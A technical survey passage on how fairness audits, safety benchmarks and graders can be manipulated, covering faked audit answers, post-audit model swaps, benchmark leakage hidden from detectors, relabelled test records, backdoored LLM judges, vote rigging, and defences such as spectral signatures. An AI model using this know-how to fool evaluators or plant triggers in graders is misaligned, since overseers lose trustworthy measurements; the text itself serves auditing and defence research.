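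A company may not need to change many answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to get a demographic parity difference below an auditor's limit, it must change at least

$$m = (\text{true difference} - \text{limit}) \times n_{\min}$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of people in the smaller group of the test. Hiding 0.01 of unfairness in a balanced test of 400 people takes only two false answers. If the auditor tests 500 men and 500 women, with a limit of 0.1, the lender needs 40. If the test includes only 50 women, it needs four. Auditors can therefore make cheating harder by including enough people from the smaller group.

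Auditors can also include check questions for which they already know the model's real answer, for example because they asked the same questions earlier as ordinary customers. If 20 of the 1,000 questions are checks and 40 false answers are spread at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. This assumes that the lender can't tell which questions are checks.

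Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor checks. The company must answer many more questions than the auditor will check, and it commits to all its answers beforehand so that it can't change them during the audit. The auditor then retrieves some of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones.

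Suppose the lender has to answer for all 10,000 applicants, and the auditor reads the answers for 500 men and 500 women without revealing which ones. The lender then has to falsify answers throughout the full set. It also needs a safety margin, because the sample could show a gap above the limit by chance. To pass with about 95% probability, it would have to cut the gap in the full set from 0.18 to about 0.05, which takes around 650 false answers. With 6.5% of all answers false instead of 4%, 20 check questions would catch the lender about 74% of the time.

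The number of false answers rises more than 16-fold here, but the chance that check questions detect them rises much less, because it depends on the share of answers that are false, and only the safety margin increases that share. In simulations based on the formulas, Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the test often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small, even with 50 check questions, for a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up about 8% of the records.

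### What an auditor's own knowledge adds

An auditor who can't obtain the model's real answers may still know what sensible answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this knowledge a prior and define it as the set of models the auditor would find plausible for the task. A company passes only if its answers look both fair and plausible.

The paper's first theorem is that this check always fails if the company knows the prior and at least one plausible model is also fair, because the company can submit that model's answers. Auditors should therefore not rely on public datasets for this check, and should keep at least part of their labelled data private.

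Suppose the auditor has private labels showing who repaid in a test of 500 men and 500 women, and the lender's honest answers differ from the labels in 10% of cases. To report equal approval rates, the lender changes 45 men's approvals to refusals and 45 women's refusals to approvals. If the labels mark 300 men and 210 women as deserving a loan, most of the changed answers will not match the labels. Mismatches could rise to 19% of cases, which would look suspicious.

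If the labels instead mark 255 people in each group as deserving, the lender's real model must be wrong about many of these people, and the lender may correct its own errors by moving towards equal rates. The disagreement could fall as low as 1%, which would make the false answers look better than the honest ones.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' second theorem gives the exact chance of detection, which depends on the number of test records and on two distances: how far the auditor's labels are from equal rates, and how much disagreement the auditor tolerates. The chance is zero if the labels already give equal rates, and detection is certain if the two distances are equal. The theorem assumes that the company makes the smallest change that equalises the rates, that every honest model falls within the auditor's tolerance, and that all models within it are equally likely. Under these assumptions,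 an auditor can calculate before the audit whether a dataset is worth using.

It is hard to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. In experiments on employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, companies could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was often the model's entire gap. The researchers then set the tolerance at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train and increased the number of labelled records from 100 to 5,000.

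The gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero when the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling. On the other tasks, a company could still cheat to some extent, however many records the auditor had. Even good models make many mistakes on a hard task, so the auditor has to tolerate errors, and a company can hide false answers among them. The method therefore suits tasks where good models nearly always agree with the labels. Lending is unlikely to be one of them, since nobody can predict repayment that well.

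### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every audit question honestly and then replace the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask what a single audit can still guarantee in that case. They assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, such as a linear model, and that the new model is of the same type. They also assume that the new model gives the same answers as the old one to every audit question, since otherwise the auditor could expose the change by asking again.

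Let $\hat{\mu}$ be the auditor's estimate of the demographic parity difference, $\mu(h')$ the real difference for a model $h'$, and $S$ the set of people whom the auditor asked about. An audit is manipulation-proof to within $\epsilon$ if

$$|\mu(h') - \hat{\mu}| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every allowed model } h' \text{ that agrees with the audited model on } S.$$

With a simple model, it can be easy to limit how much a company can change the result after the audit. Suppose a lender approves everyone above an income cutoff, with separate cutoffs for men and women. The auditor asks whether the lender would approve a man with the median income, then one about halfway up or down the remaining range, and so on. Ten questions give the share of men approved to within about 0.1 percentage points, and ten more do the same for women. Any cutoffs consistent with those answers give almost the same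 gap in approval rates, so the lender can't change the gap much later without contradicting an answer.

A random sample can give an accurate estimate without protecting the audit against later changes to the model. In Yan and Zhang's example, the model can treat each person independently, and the auditor asks about half of one group. The estimate for the current model is good, but the company can later change its decisions for the other half and move the gap between groups by up to 0.5.

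Their best strategy picks each question to minimize the number of further questions needed after the least helpful answer. Even estimating roughly how many questions this strategy needs is computationally infeasible in general. They also give a practical alternative that needs more questions but stays within a modest factor of the optimum. An auditor who knows that the company uses a simple model should use targeted questions like these rather than a random sample.

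### Why large models defeat clever questions

This advantage disappears when the model is flexible enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company whose type of model can produce any pattern of decisions at all. They prove that the range of gaps the company could switch to after the audit is

$$2 - (a + b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose. No strategy, however clever, can therefore beat a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

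In the lender's case, an audit of 500 people per group covers 10% of each, so the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The company could keep its answers for those people, approve the other 4,500 men and refuse the other 4,500 women. The approval rates would then be about 96% for men and 4% for women, a gap of 0.92 in favour of men. If the company instead refused those men and approved those women, the gap would be 0.88 in favour of women. To narrow the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of the people in each group.

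No real lender would approve every other man, and few models can produce every possible pattern. Godinot and colleagues therefore prove a second result under a weaker assumption, that the model can match any answers the auditor might have recorded and still decide almost everyone else's case by group. Again, no choice of questions improves the guarantee. They conclude that auditors can't check the large models now in use more efficiently than by random sampling.

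They also tested linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees (large collections of small trees) with about 500 settings. More flexible models generally left more room for a later change. On Adult and COMPAS, the most accurate settings left very little room, so a company that only wanted an accurate model would be easy to audit. But a dishonest company could choose the settings that left the most room and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

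Auditors of large models therefore gain little from designing better questions. Godinot and colleagues argue that regulators need something beyond the ability to ask questions, such as access to the model itself or a company certificate that others can verify.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) instead limits what the auditor sees. Each question involves one person from every protected group, and the auditor never sees the model's decision about any one of them. This makes it harder for an auditor to copy a confidential model, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. However, it probably does not overcome the 2024 limit, because comparisons among the people in the audit do not restrict how a fully flexible model treats everyone else.

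### How much a company can always change

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate the minimum harm that a company can do after an audit, even against the best possible choice of audit records. They assume that the company can use any model that keeps its answers to the audit questions and that it wants to widen the gap as much as possible. If the auditor can check $B$ people, the company can increase the demographic parity difference by at least

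$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. $N$ is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other group.

The lender has refused 2,000 men and approved 2,100 women, so $N$ is 4,100. If the auditor checks 1,000 people, the company can still widen the gap by at least (4,100 − 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.62. The bound falls to zero only if the auditor checks all 4,100 of these people, who make up 41% of the file.

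An auditor who did this might sample 500 refused men and 500 approved women. The measured approval rates would then be 0% and 100%, and the auditor would learn nothing useful about the current model. Verma and colleagues therefore also study audits whose measured gap must be close to the true one. With equal numbers of men and women and a tolerance of 0.05, the lender can widen the gap by at least 0.70, according to their formula.

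Even this is optimistic for the auditor, because Verma and colleagues ignore the direction of the gap. A sample in which women appear to be favoured by 0.23 therefore counts as close to the true gap of 0.18 in favour of men. If the sample also had to show the right direction, the minimum in this example would be about 0.73, compared with about 0.74 for a random sample of the same size. So if an auditor wants an accurate picture of the current model, choosing records cleverly does almost nothing to limit what a fully flexible model does later.

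Verma and colleagues' experiments with real models gave much less alarming results. They used logistic regression and a small neural network on data about students, borrowers and offenders, and searched for the most biased model that would still give the answers recorded in the audit. The increase in bias was consistently smaller than the bound. On COMPAS, a logistic regression model could change very little once the audit covered more than about 50 people. It therefore helps an auditor a lot to know that a company uses a simple model and can't secretly replace it with a complex one.

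All these guarantees concern a single audit. Asking the same questions again doesn't help, because the company has kept those answers the same. But if the lender has widened the gap to 0.8, a random sample of 500 new men and 500 new women from the lender's decisions since the first audit will almost certainly show it, however complex the model is. Verma and colleagues likewise suggest repeated audits and monitoring the model in use to narrow the gap between what a single audit can guarantee and what regulators need.

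## Leaked test questions, altered labels and compromised graders

Many safety tests and some bias tests use public questions, an answer key and a grader instead of the audited company's records, so the company can't hand over a flattering sample. But the model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain errors, and the grader may give wrong verdicts, whether by accident or on purpose.

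### How test questions get into training data

Leakage is verbatim when the training data contain a test question word for word, and paraphrased when they contain the same problem in other words. In both cases, the test material is no longer independent of the training data. A developer can also train a model on many new problems in the test's format. This compromises independence less clearly, because the practice can teach a real skill as well as patterns specific to that test.

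Questions from popular benchmarks often turn up in forums, blog posts and teaching material, as *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes. Test questions can also leak into training data in paraphrased form. This can be deliberate, when a publisher rewords the questions to avoid detection. According to *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), it can also happen by accident, when a model trains on online discussions of a test or on examples that another model wrote.

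In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for leaked test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, to measure how common leakage is. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data. One post-training dataset contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this mistake.

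Reworded copies were far more common. Spiesberger and colleagues found them for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. They count a training example as a copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. This definition is broad, and some MBPP problems are so basic that almost any large collection of code would contain a match. Still, the Olmo team had filtered its data in the standard way, and none of the published filters the researchers tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

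The researchers then tested how much such copies raise a score. They fine-tuned three models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each leaked question had four copies, a rate based on what they had found in the Olmo data. On the other half of MuSR, whose questions had not leaked, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained only on ordinary examples. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training.

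An evaluator therefore can't correct a score just by dropping the leaked questions, because the remaining ones benefit too.

The clearest figures on training for style come from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

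### How far the checks can be trusted

An evaluator who has the training data can search it for long runs of words, such as 13 in a row, that also occur in the test. This finds verbatim leakage but misses most reworded questions. Without the training data, the evaluator has to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour.

Unusual confidence is one sign that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. Dataset inference compares how well the model predicts the benchmark's text with how well it predicts similar text that it can't have seen. Another method, CoDeC, measures how the model's confidence about an item changes after it is shown a few others from the same benchmark. These examples usually raise its confidence when the material is unfamiliar, but they raise it less, or even lower it, when the model has memorised the material.

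The order of the questions can also reveal whether a model was trained on a benchmark. For a model that has never been trained on the benchmark file, the published order should be no more predictable than a random one. If the published order is more predictable to the model than each of 99 shuffled versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1%. This check works only if the model was trained on the questions in their original order.

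Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran 335 checks of this kind on 25 models, using two versions of dataset inference and CoDeC. Only 201 (60%) were correct. In one task, the models had trained on half of the datasets. Standard dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, but CoDeC flagged every dataset and so was right in only 16. Dataset inference also raised false alarms when the comparison text differed in kind from the benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claims about leakage.

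Evaluators can also ask a model to pick a question's original wording from several versions. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows why this test needs a control. Two commercial models picked the original wording of place descriptions more often than the 25% expected by chance, which looks like memorisation. But they did so at almost the same rate with unpublished descriptions, because the style of the unaltered text made them more likely to pick it.

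Fresh questions avoid some of these problems. If a model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty, it may have memorised the old ones. But models are also sensitive to wording for other reasons. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed the original question and got the paraphrase right, which leakage can't explain. Evaluators should therefore compare how many answers became wrong with how many became right before they blame leakage for a drop. New questions can also leak quickly, since a model with internet access may find them on the day they come out.

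A check that finds nothing may simply be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the number of questions $m$ that an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting leakage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of questions that leaked, and $e$ is the gap between the detector's average scores on leaked and clean questions, in standard deviations. If $e$ is 0.5 and the whole benchmark leaked, 25 questions are enough. If only a tenth of it leaked, the evaluator needs about 2,500, which is more than many safety benchmarks contain. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when the required number of questions is small, so it is only a rough guide. In their experiments, verbatim copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases.

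### When someone hides the leak

Developers who leak questions on purpose can make detection even harder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half the questions from six benchmarks to models learning to reason step by step. This raised one model's average score by about 9 points over clean training. At first, some of the ten detectors they tried could tell the leaked questions from the rest.

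After another common stage of training, most detectors did little better than guessing, though the model still scored about 5 points higher than a clean model put through the same stages. When the researchers instead leaked the questions to finished reasoning models, almost all detectors performed near chance from the start. The models had also become more confident about similar questions that had not leaked, so a detector that compared the two detected little difference. This fits Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that leakage raises scores on the rest of a benchmark.

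A positive result from a well-controlled check is still useful evidence of leakage, but a negative one offers little protection against a developer who wants to hide it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies leaks by the defences they defeat, also argues that detection can establish that something is wrong but cannot rule problems out.

### Refusing and staying neutral on familiar wording

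Most contamination studies use mathematics or programming, where each question has its own answer. In a safety test, the right response to nearly every dangerous request is a refusal. A model that recognises the kind of request used in tests can therefore do well without memorising any answers.

The bias benchmark BBQ has a similar weakness. When one of its questions doesn't give enough information to answer, the correct choice is always the one that says so. BBQ partly guards against this by including versions that do give enough information, so a model that always stays neutral loses marks. But a model could still learn to be neutral in BBQ's format and rely on stereotypes elsewhere. Direct evidence on whether this happens is hard to find.

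Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets are full of openly alarming words that real attackers would rarely use. They reworded the requests to remove these cues while keeping the harmful aim. Across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the average rate of harmful answers rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

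Any safety training can teach a model to refuse requests that contain alarming words, so this result doesn't show that the test questions had leaked. The assumption that the test inputs were representative fails, because a low failure rate on alarming requests is weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests in milder wording. The true increase could be smaller than measured, because a language model judged the answers and the rewording may have made some requests less clearly harmful, but it would have to be much smaller for the original scores to be valid.

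Golchin and Wetter also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. A failure rate on AdvBench therefore rests on fewer than 520 independent observations, so the usual margin of error is too narrow.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested how well ten safety classifiers recognised harmful requests, using public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some classifiers had trained on the public prompts. But many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research, so they may also have been harder. A fairer comparison would use new prompts that match the public ones in type and difficulty.

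Rewording alone does not always increase failures. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on HarmBench requests in 60 languages, using one main template and several paraphrases of it. Six of the models gave fewer harmful answers with the paraphrases than with the main template, although the paraphrases had led to more on another test set, WildGuard. Yet three models gave a harmful answer to at least one variant of every request they had refused in its original form. Some failures are likely with hundreds of variants per request, but a single refusal of the public wording is weak evidence of safety.

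### Wrong labels and wrong groups

A test can't reliably score a model if its answer key contains errors. False labels can reach the test through the training file, as in the earlier example of the poisoned loan file. Somebody can also alter only the test records, and a few changes are enough to distort the results for a small group.

Suppose an auditor tests the lender's model on 1,000 records, 60 of them from applicants over 65. Among the 940 younger applicants, 500 are labeled as deserving a loan, and the model approves 450 of those, or 90%. Among the 60 older applicants, 20 are labeled as deserving, and the model approves 14 of those, or 70%. The gap between those rates, the equal opportunity difference, is 0.20. Regardless of label, the model approves 470 of the younger applicants (50%) and 21 of the older ones (35%), which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.70.

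An employee now changes the labels of four older applicants from deserving to undeserving, choosing people whom the model refused. Among the 16 older applicants still marked as deserving, 14 have approval, so their rate rises to 87.5%. Alternatively, the employee leaves the labels alone and records eight refused older applicants, four of them deserving, as under 65:

| Measure | Correct file | Four labels changed | Eight ages changed |
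|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Changing fewer than 1% of the records thus lets the lender pass all three measures at the common thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8. Four similar label changes among the younger applicants would have moved the equal opportunity difference by less than 0.01.

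Careless errors usually do less damage per record, because nobody has chosen where they fall. If 10% of the labels in this file were wrong at random, the measured approval rate for deserving applicants would drop in both groups, and the gap between the groups would average about 0.22 instead of 0.20. A single audit could be further off, because its result depends on only about 20 older applicants. Errors that are more common in one group, for example because annotators misread its dialect, would also distort the comparison.

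Real datasets have error rates of that size. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites an analysis that found errors in 30% of 1,000 labels sampled from Google's emotions dataset. Another analysis found that up to 37% of the annotations in MS COCO, a large image dataset, were wrong. These figures cover whole datasets rather than test sets alone, and emotion labels are partly a matter of opinion.

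Rechecking labels works better against carelessness than against tampering. If an auditor rechecks 100 random records from the lender's file, the sample will give a fair estimate of a 10% error rate, but it has only about a 34% chance of including any of the four altered labels. Rechecking all 60 older applicants would find all four.

### Graders that give the wrong verdict

A safety test usually has no fixed answer key, so its score depends on the grader's verdicts. Some graders fail for ordinary reasons. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automated scoring, found that the model Llama left out the expected answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry transcripts. In 17 of those 25, it gave the correct value elsewhere, so a program that looked only for the answer line would have missed it.

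Classifiers can also learn misleading patterns from unbalanced training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines safety classifiers that treat refusal phrases as a sign that an answer is safe. Such a grader may undercount harmful answers even though nobody has tampered with it.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models that grade other models' answers, so that the judge gave a high score to any answer containing a trigger. The attacker's own model had learned to include the trigger in every answer. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. An attacker with full control of the training data could raise the score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5, while one who could only plant text on the web gained about 20%.

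In the same study, poisoning 10% of the training data of a judge that screens prompts for toxicity made it pass toxic prompts as harmless more than 80% of the time. Because a poisoned judge grades ordinary answers normally, comparing its verdicts with human graders' verdicts may not reveal the problem. Averaging the parameters of several judges almost eliminated the backdoor in the main experiments. These attacks required access to the judge's training data, so the figures are most relevant to judges built from shared datasets or downloaded models.

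The consequences are worse if a developer uses one compromised classifier both to filter training data and to score the safety test. Suppose the classifier passes any harmful text that contains a certain phrase. Harmful documents with the phrase stay in the training data, and the model learns to write similar text. In a test of 1,000 requests, the model gives 30 harmful answers, all containing the phrase. An independent grader that misses one harmful answer in ten would count about 27, while the compromised classifier would count none. The developer might take this as proof that the filter had worked.

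Tong and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but the reasoning also applies to unintentional errors. Any kind of harm the classifier overlooks will pass through the filter and go uncounted in the test. A developer can reduce this risk by having people, or a classifier built from different data, score at least part of the test.

### Votes and selective submission

On Chatbot Arena, the users who vote are the graders. The leaderboard converts their votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

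Voting-based leaderboards hide the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could recognise a chosen model's replies with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations, moving a model from second place to first took about 700 dishonest votes, and moving one from fifth to first took about 3,100. The attacker would need about 45,000 and 206,000 interactions respectively, because the chosen model appears only occasionally. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred votes could improve a model's ranking if the attacker also voted in contests between other models.

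Both studies ran offline. The organisers worked with the researchers on the first study and said they knew of no real attempt to rig the votes. They already blocked bots and limited how fast users could vote, and they were adding logins and further checks.

More simply, companies can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before it released Llama 4. They argue that an undisclosed policy gave a few large companies this advantage. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows.

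LMArena also says that choosing the best version adds little. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of contests instead of 50%. A rough calculation gives a gain of similar size. With 3,000 votes, chance moves a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average.

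This addresses the complaint about luck but not the one about incentives. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from the organisers did not address companies' freedom to submit dozens of versions and publish only the highest-scoring one. If the versions differ, the practice can reward a company for pleasing voters in ways that don't make the model more useful. LMArena has since said it will mark some scores as provisional until a model has collected 2,000 new votes after its release.

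The same practice would do more harm in a safety test with fixed questions, because no new votes arrive to correct the result. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions on 1,000 dangerous requests, and each version has a true failure rate of 3%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will show a rate of about 2% by luck alone. The premise that the test material is independent no longer holds, because the developer picked the result after seeing it.

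Llama 4 is also the clearest public case of a company testing one model and releasing another. The version Meta entered on Chatbot Arena came second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. The Decoder (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. The released version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

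Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. Anyone who used those scores to judge the released model was wrongly assuming that they all came from that model.

### Whether carelessness or tampering is more common

Most of the documented cases appear to result from carelessness. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leakage they found was probably accidental. Wrong labels and faulty scoring programs have been found in ordinary use, while researchers produced the poisoned judges and rigged votes in experiments. Llama 4 is the main exception, though that case involved choosing which model to test rather than altering questions, labels or votes.

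However, deliberate leaks are harder to find than accidental ones. Accidental leaks came to light in Olmo 3 because its developers published their data, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo is unusually contaminated. A company that leaks questions on purpose has a strong reason to keep its data secret, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that outsiders would struggle to detect the leak from the model alone. Carelessness is the likelier explanation for a typical unreliable score, but it is a less safe assumption when the developer had a lot to gain and nobody else can see the training data.

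## Looking for tampering in the data

Tampering is hard to infer from a finished model's answers, so a developer, or an auditor with enough access, may prefer to search the data itself. Every search method relies on some measurable difference between the altered records and the rest, so attackers try to remove that difference.

### Odd records and repeated ones

The simplest check is to look for records unlike the others. The defender describes each record with numbers, such as an applicant's income or how often each word occurs in a document, works out what is typical, and sets aside the records furthest from it. The defender can also look for duplicates and near-duplicates, since a careless attacker may plant the same text many times. Both checks require only the data, though a clean dataset for comparison helps.

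These checks catch crude poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) compared word counts in a poisoned dataset with those in an ordinary one. The trigger was an invented word, "BadMagick", and the comparison found every poisoned record with no false alarms. A filter for unreadable text would probably also have caught the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A duplicate check might have missed them, because each document had a different opening and different random text.

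Poison that reads like ordinary text is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples, written in the style of normal mathematics training data, with 5,040 clean ones. Three anomaly detectors each flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, and most versions of the detectors caught no poison. The best version's F1 score, which combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was 0.378 out of 1. Since it flagged about as many examples as were poisoned, it caught a little over a third of the poison.

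Fairness poisoning can be even harder to detect. If a lender's employee relabels women who repaid as having defaulted, the rest of each woman's record stays accurate, and many similar people do default. Comparing each label with those of the most similar applicants would expose a few scattered changes, but not the relabelling of a whole subgroup, because the similar applicants' labels would be false too.

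### Traces inside a trained model

Poisoned examples that look normal may still have unusual internal representations in a model trained on them. An internal representation is the long list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before it produces an answer. If a trigger decides the answer, it should strongly affect that representation.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for this mark in four steps:

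1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Take all the examples with the same label and compute their average representation $\bar{r}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these representations vary the most, and give each example the score $\tau_i = ((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every label, and train a new network on the rest.

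The defender needs the training data and labels, the ability to train the network twice, and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify about 90% of images containing the trigger. After the removal step, that rate was usually within one percentage point of a clean network's.

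Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a label's examples and $\sigma$ the largest spread of the clean or poisoned representations in any direction. The scores separate almost all the poison from the clean examples if the two groups' averages are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. That distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the examples are poisoned and about $35\sigma$ when 0.5% are. The method may succeed at smaller distances, but the proof does not cover poison that is both rare and subtle.

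*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also uses the network's internal representations, but sorts them into clusters. In one test, the attacker put sticky notes on pictures of stop signs and labelled the pictures as speed limits. The network learned to answer "speed limit" for real speed limit signs because of how they look, and for the poisoned pictures because of the note. The method takes the representations from the network's last hidden layer, compresses them, and splits each label's examples into two clusters. More than 99% of the time, a poisoned example landed in a different cluster from the clean ones.

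The split happens even if nothing is wrong, so the defender has to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. Clean data tended to divide into two clusters of similar size, so a small cluster is a warning sign, as is a large gap between the clusters. The defender can also retrain the network without a cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, their speed limit labels are probably false.

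Both methods do worse against subtler attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger. In each test, spectral signatures flagged 135 images from a set that contained 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the researchers had given the defence the label to search. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned images are hard to separate when the trigger is faint, such as a single altered pixel.

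False alarms are also a problem, because clean data can split sharply into clusters. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many sets of clean images split more sharply than sets with backdoored images. The study did not test poisoning directly, since its triggers exploited weaknesses in models that nobody had poisoned.

Researchers are still adapting these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies spectral signatures to models that process code. But *TraceGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker can adjust poisoned examples until they lack whatever feature a detector uses, and that some published attacks already reduce the separation between clean and poisoned representations.

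### When the small cluster is a group of people

Treating a small, separate cluster as suspicious is risky when the records describe people. In the earlier example of the lender's file, 40 of the 1,000 applicants were women with long career breaks, and an attacker changed their labels from approval to refusal. Suppose clustering separates these women from everyone else. They make up 40 of the 460 refusals in the poisoned file (9%) and 40 of the 580 approvals in the clean file (7%). A defender who deletes every cluster smaller than 10% would delete their records from both files. This removes the false labels from the poisoned file, but in the clean file it removes every example of a woman with a long career break who deserves a loan.

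Chen and colleagues' retraining check does better. If the 40 women otherwise resemble approved applicants, a model trained without them would probably approve them, which matches their labels in the clean file but not in the poisoned one. However, the same mismatch would appear if career breaks really did make default more likely, because the model's training data would contain no career breaks. The check shows that a group's labels differ from what the rest of the file predicts, but someone still has to use repayment records to find out whether the labels are right.

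Chen and colleagues report that their method worked even when a label covered several sub-populations, but they tested it on images and film reviews, not on records of people.

Removing outliers can also harm a minority when there is no poison. The spectral method removes one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every label. With a limit of 250, it would remove 3,750 of the CIFAR-10 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Members of a small group are more likely to be removed because the majority largely determines what counts as typical. Suppose a file of 10,000 applicants includes 500 from a minority, and a filter removes the 200 most unusual records. If half of these belong to the minority, the minority loses 20% of its records and the majority about 1%. Any poison the filter misses then makes up a larger share of the minority's data, and in Konstantinov and Lampert's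 theorem that share limits how fair a model can be.

Direct measurements of this side effect in poisoning defences are hard to find. A defender can reduce it by comparing each record with others from the same group, though estimates of what is normal are less reliable for small groups. An auditor can at least ask how many records the filter removed from each group and what labels they had.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

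Influence methods start from something the model does and look for the training records responsible. If $G$ measures the behaviour, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, the influence of a record $z$ is

$$I(z) = G(\hat{\theta}_{D}) - G(\hat{\theta}_{D \setminus z}),$$

where $\hat{\theta}_{D}$ are the parameters after training on the full dataset $D$, and $\hat{\theta}_{D \setminus z}$ are the parameters after training on everything except $z$. A large positive value means that the record widens the gap. Retraining once per record is impractical for large models, so researchers estimate how the parameters would shift instead.

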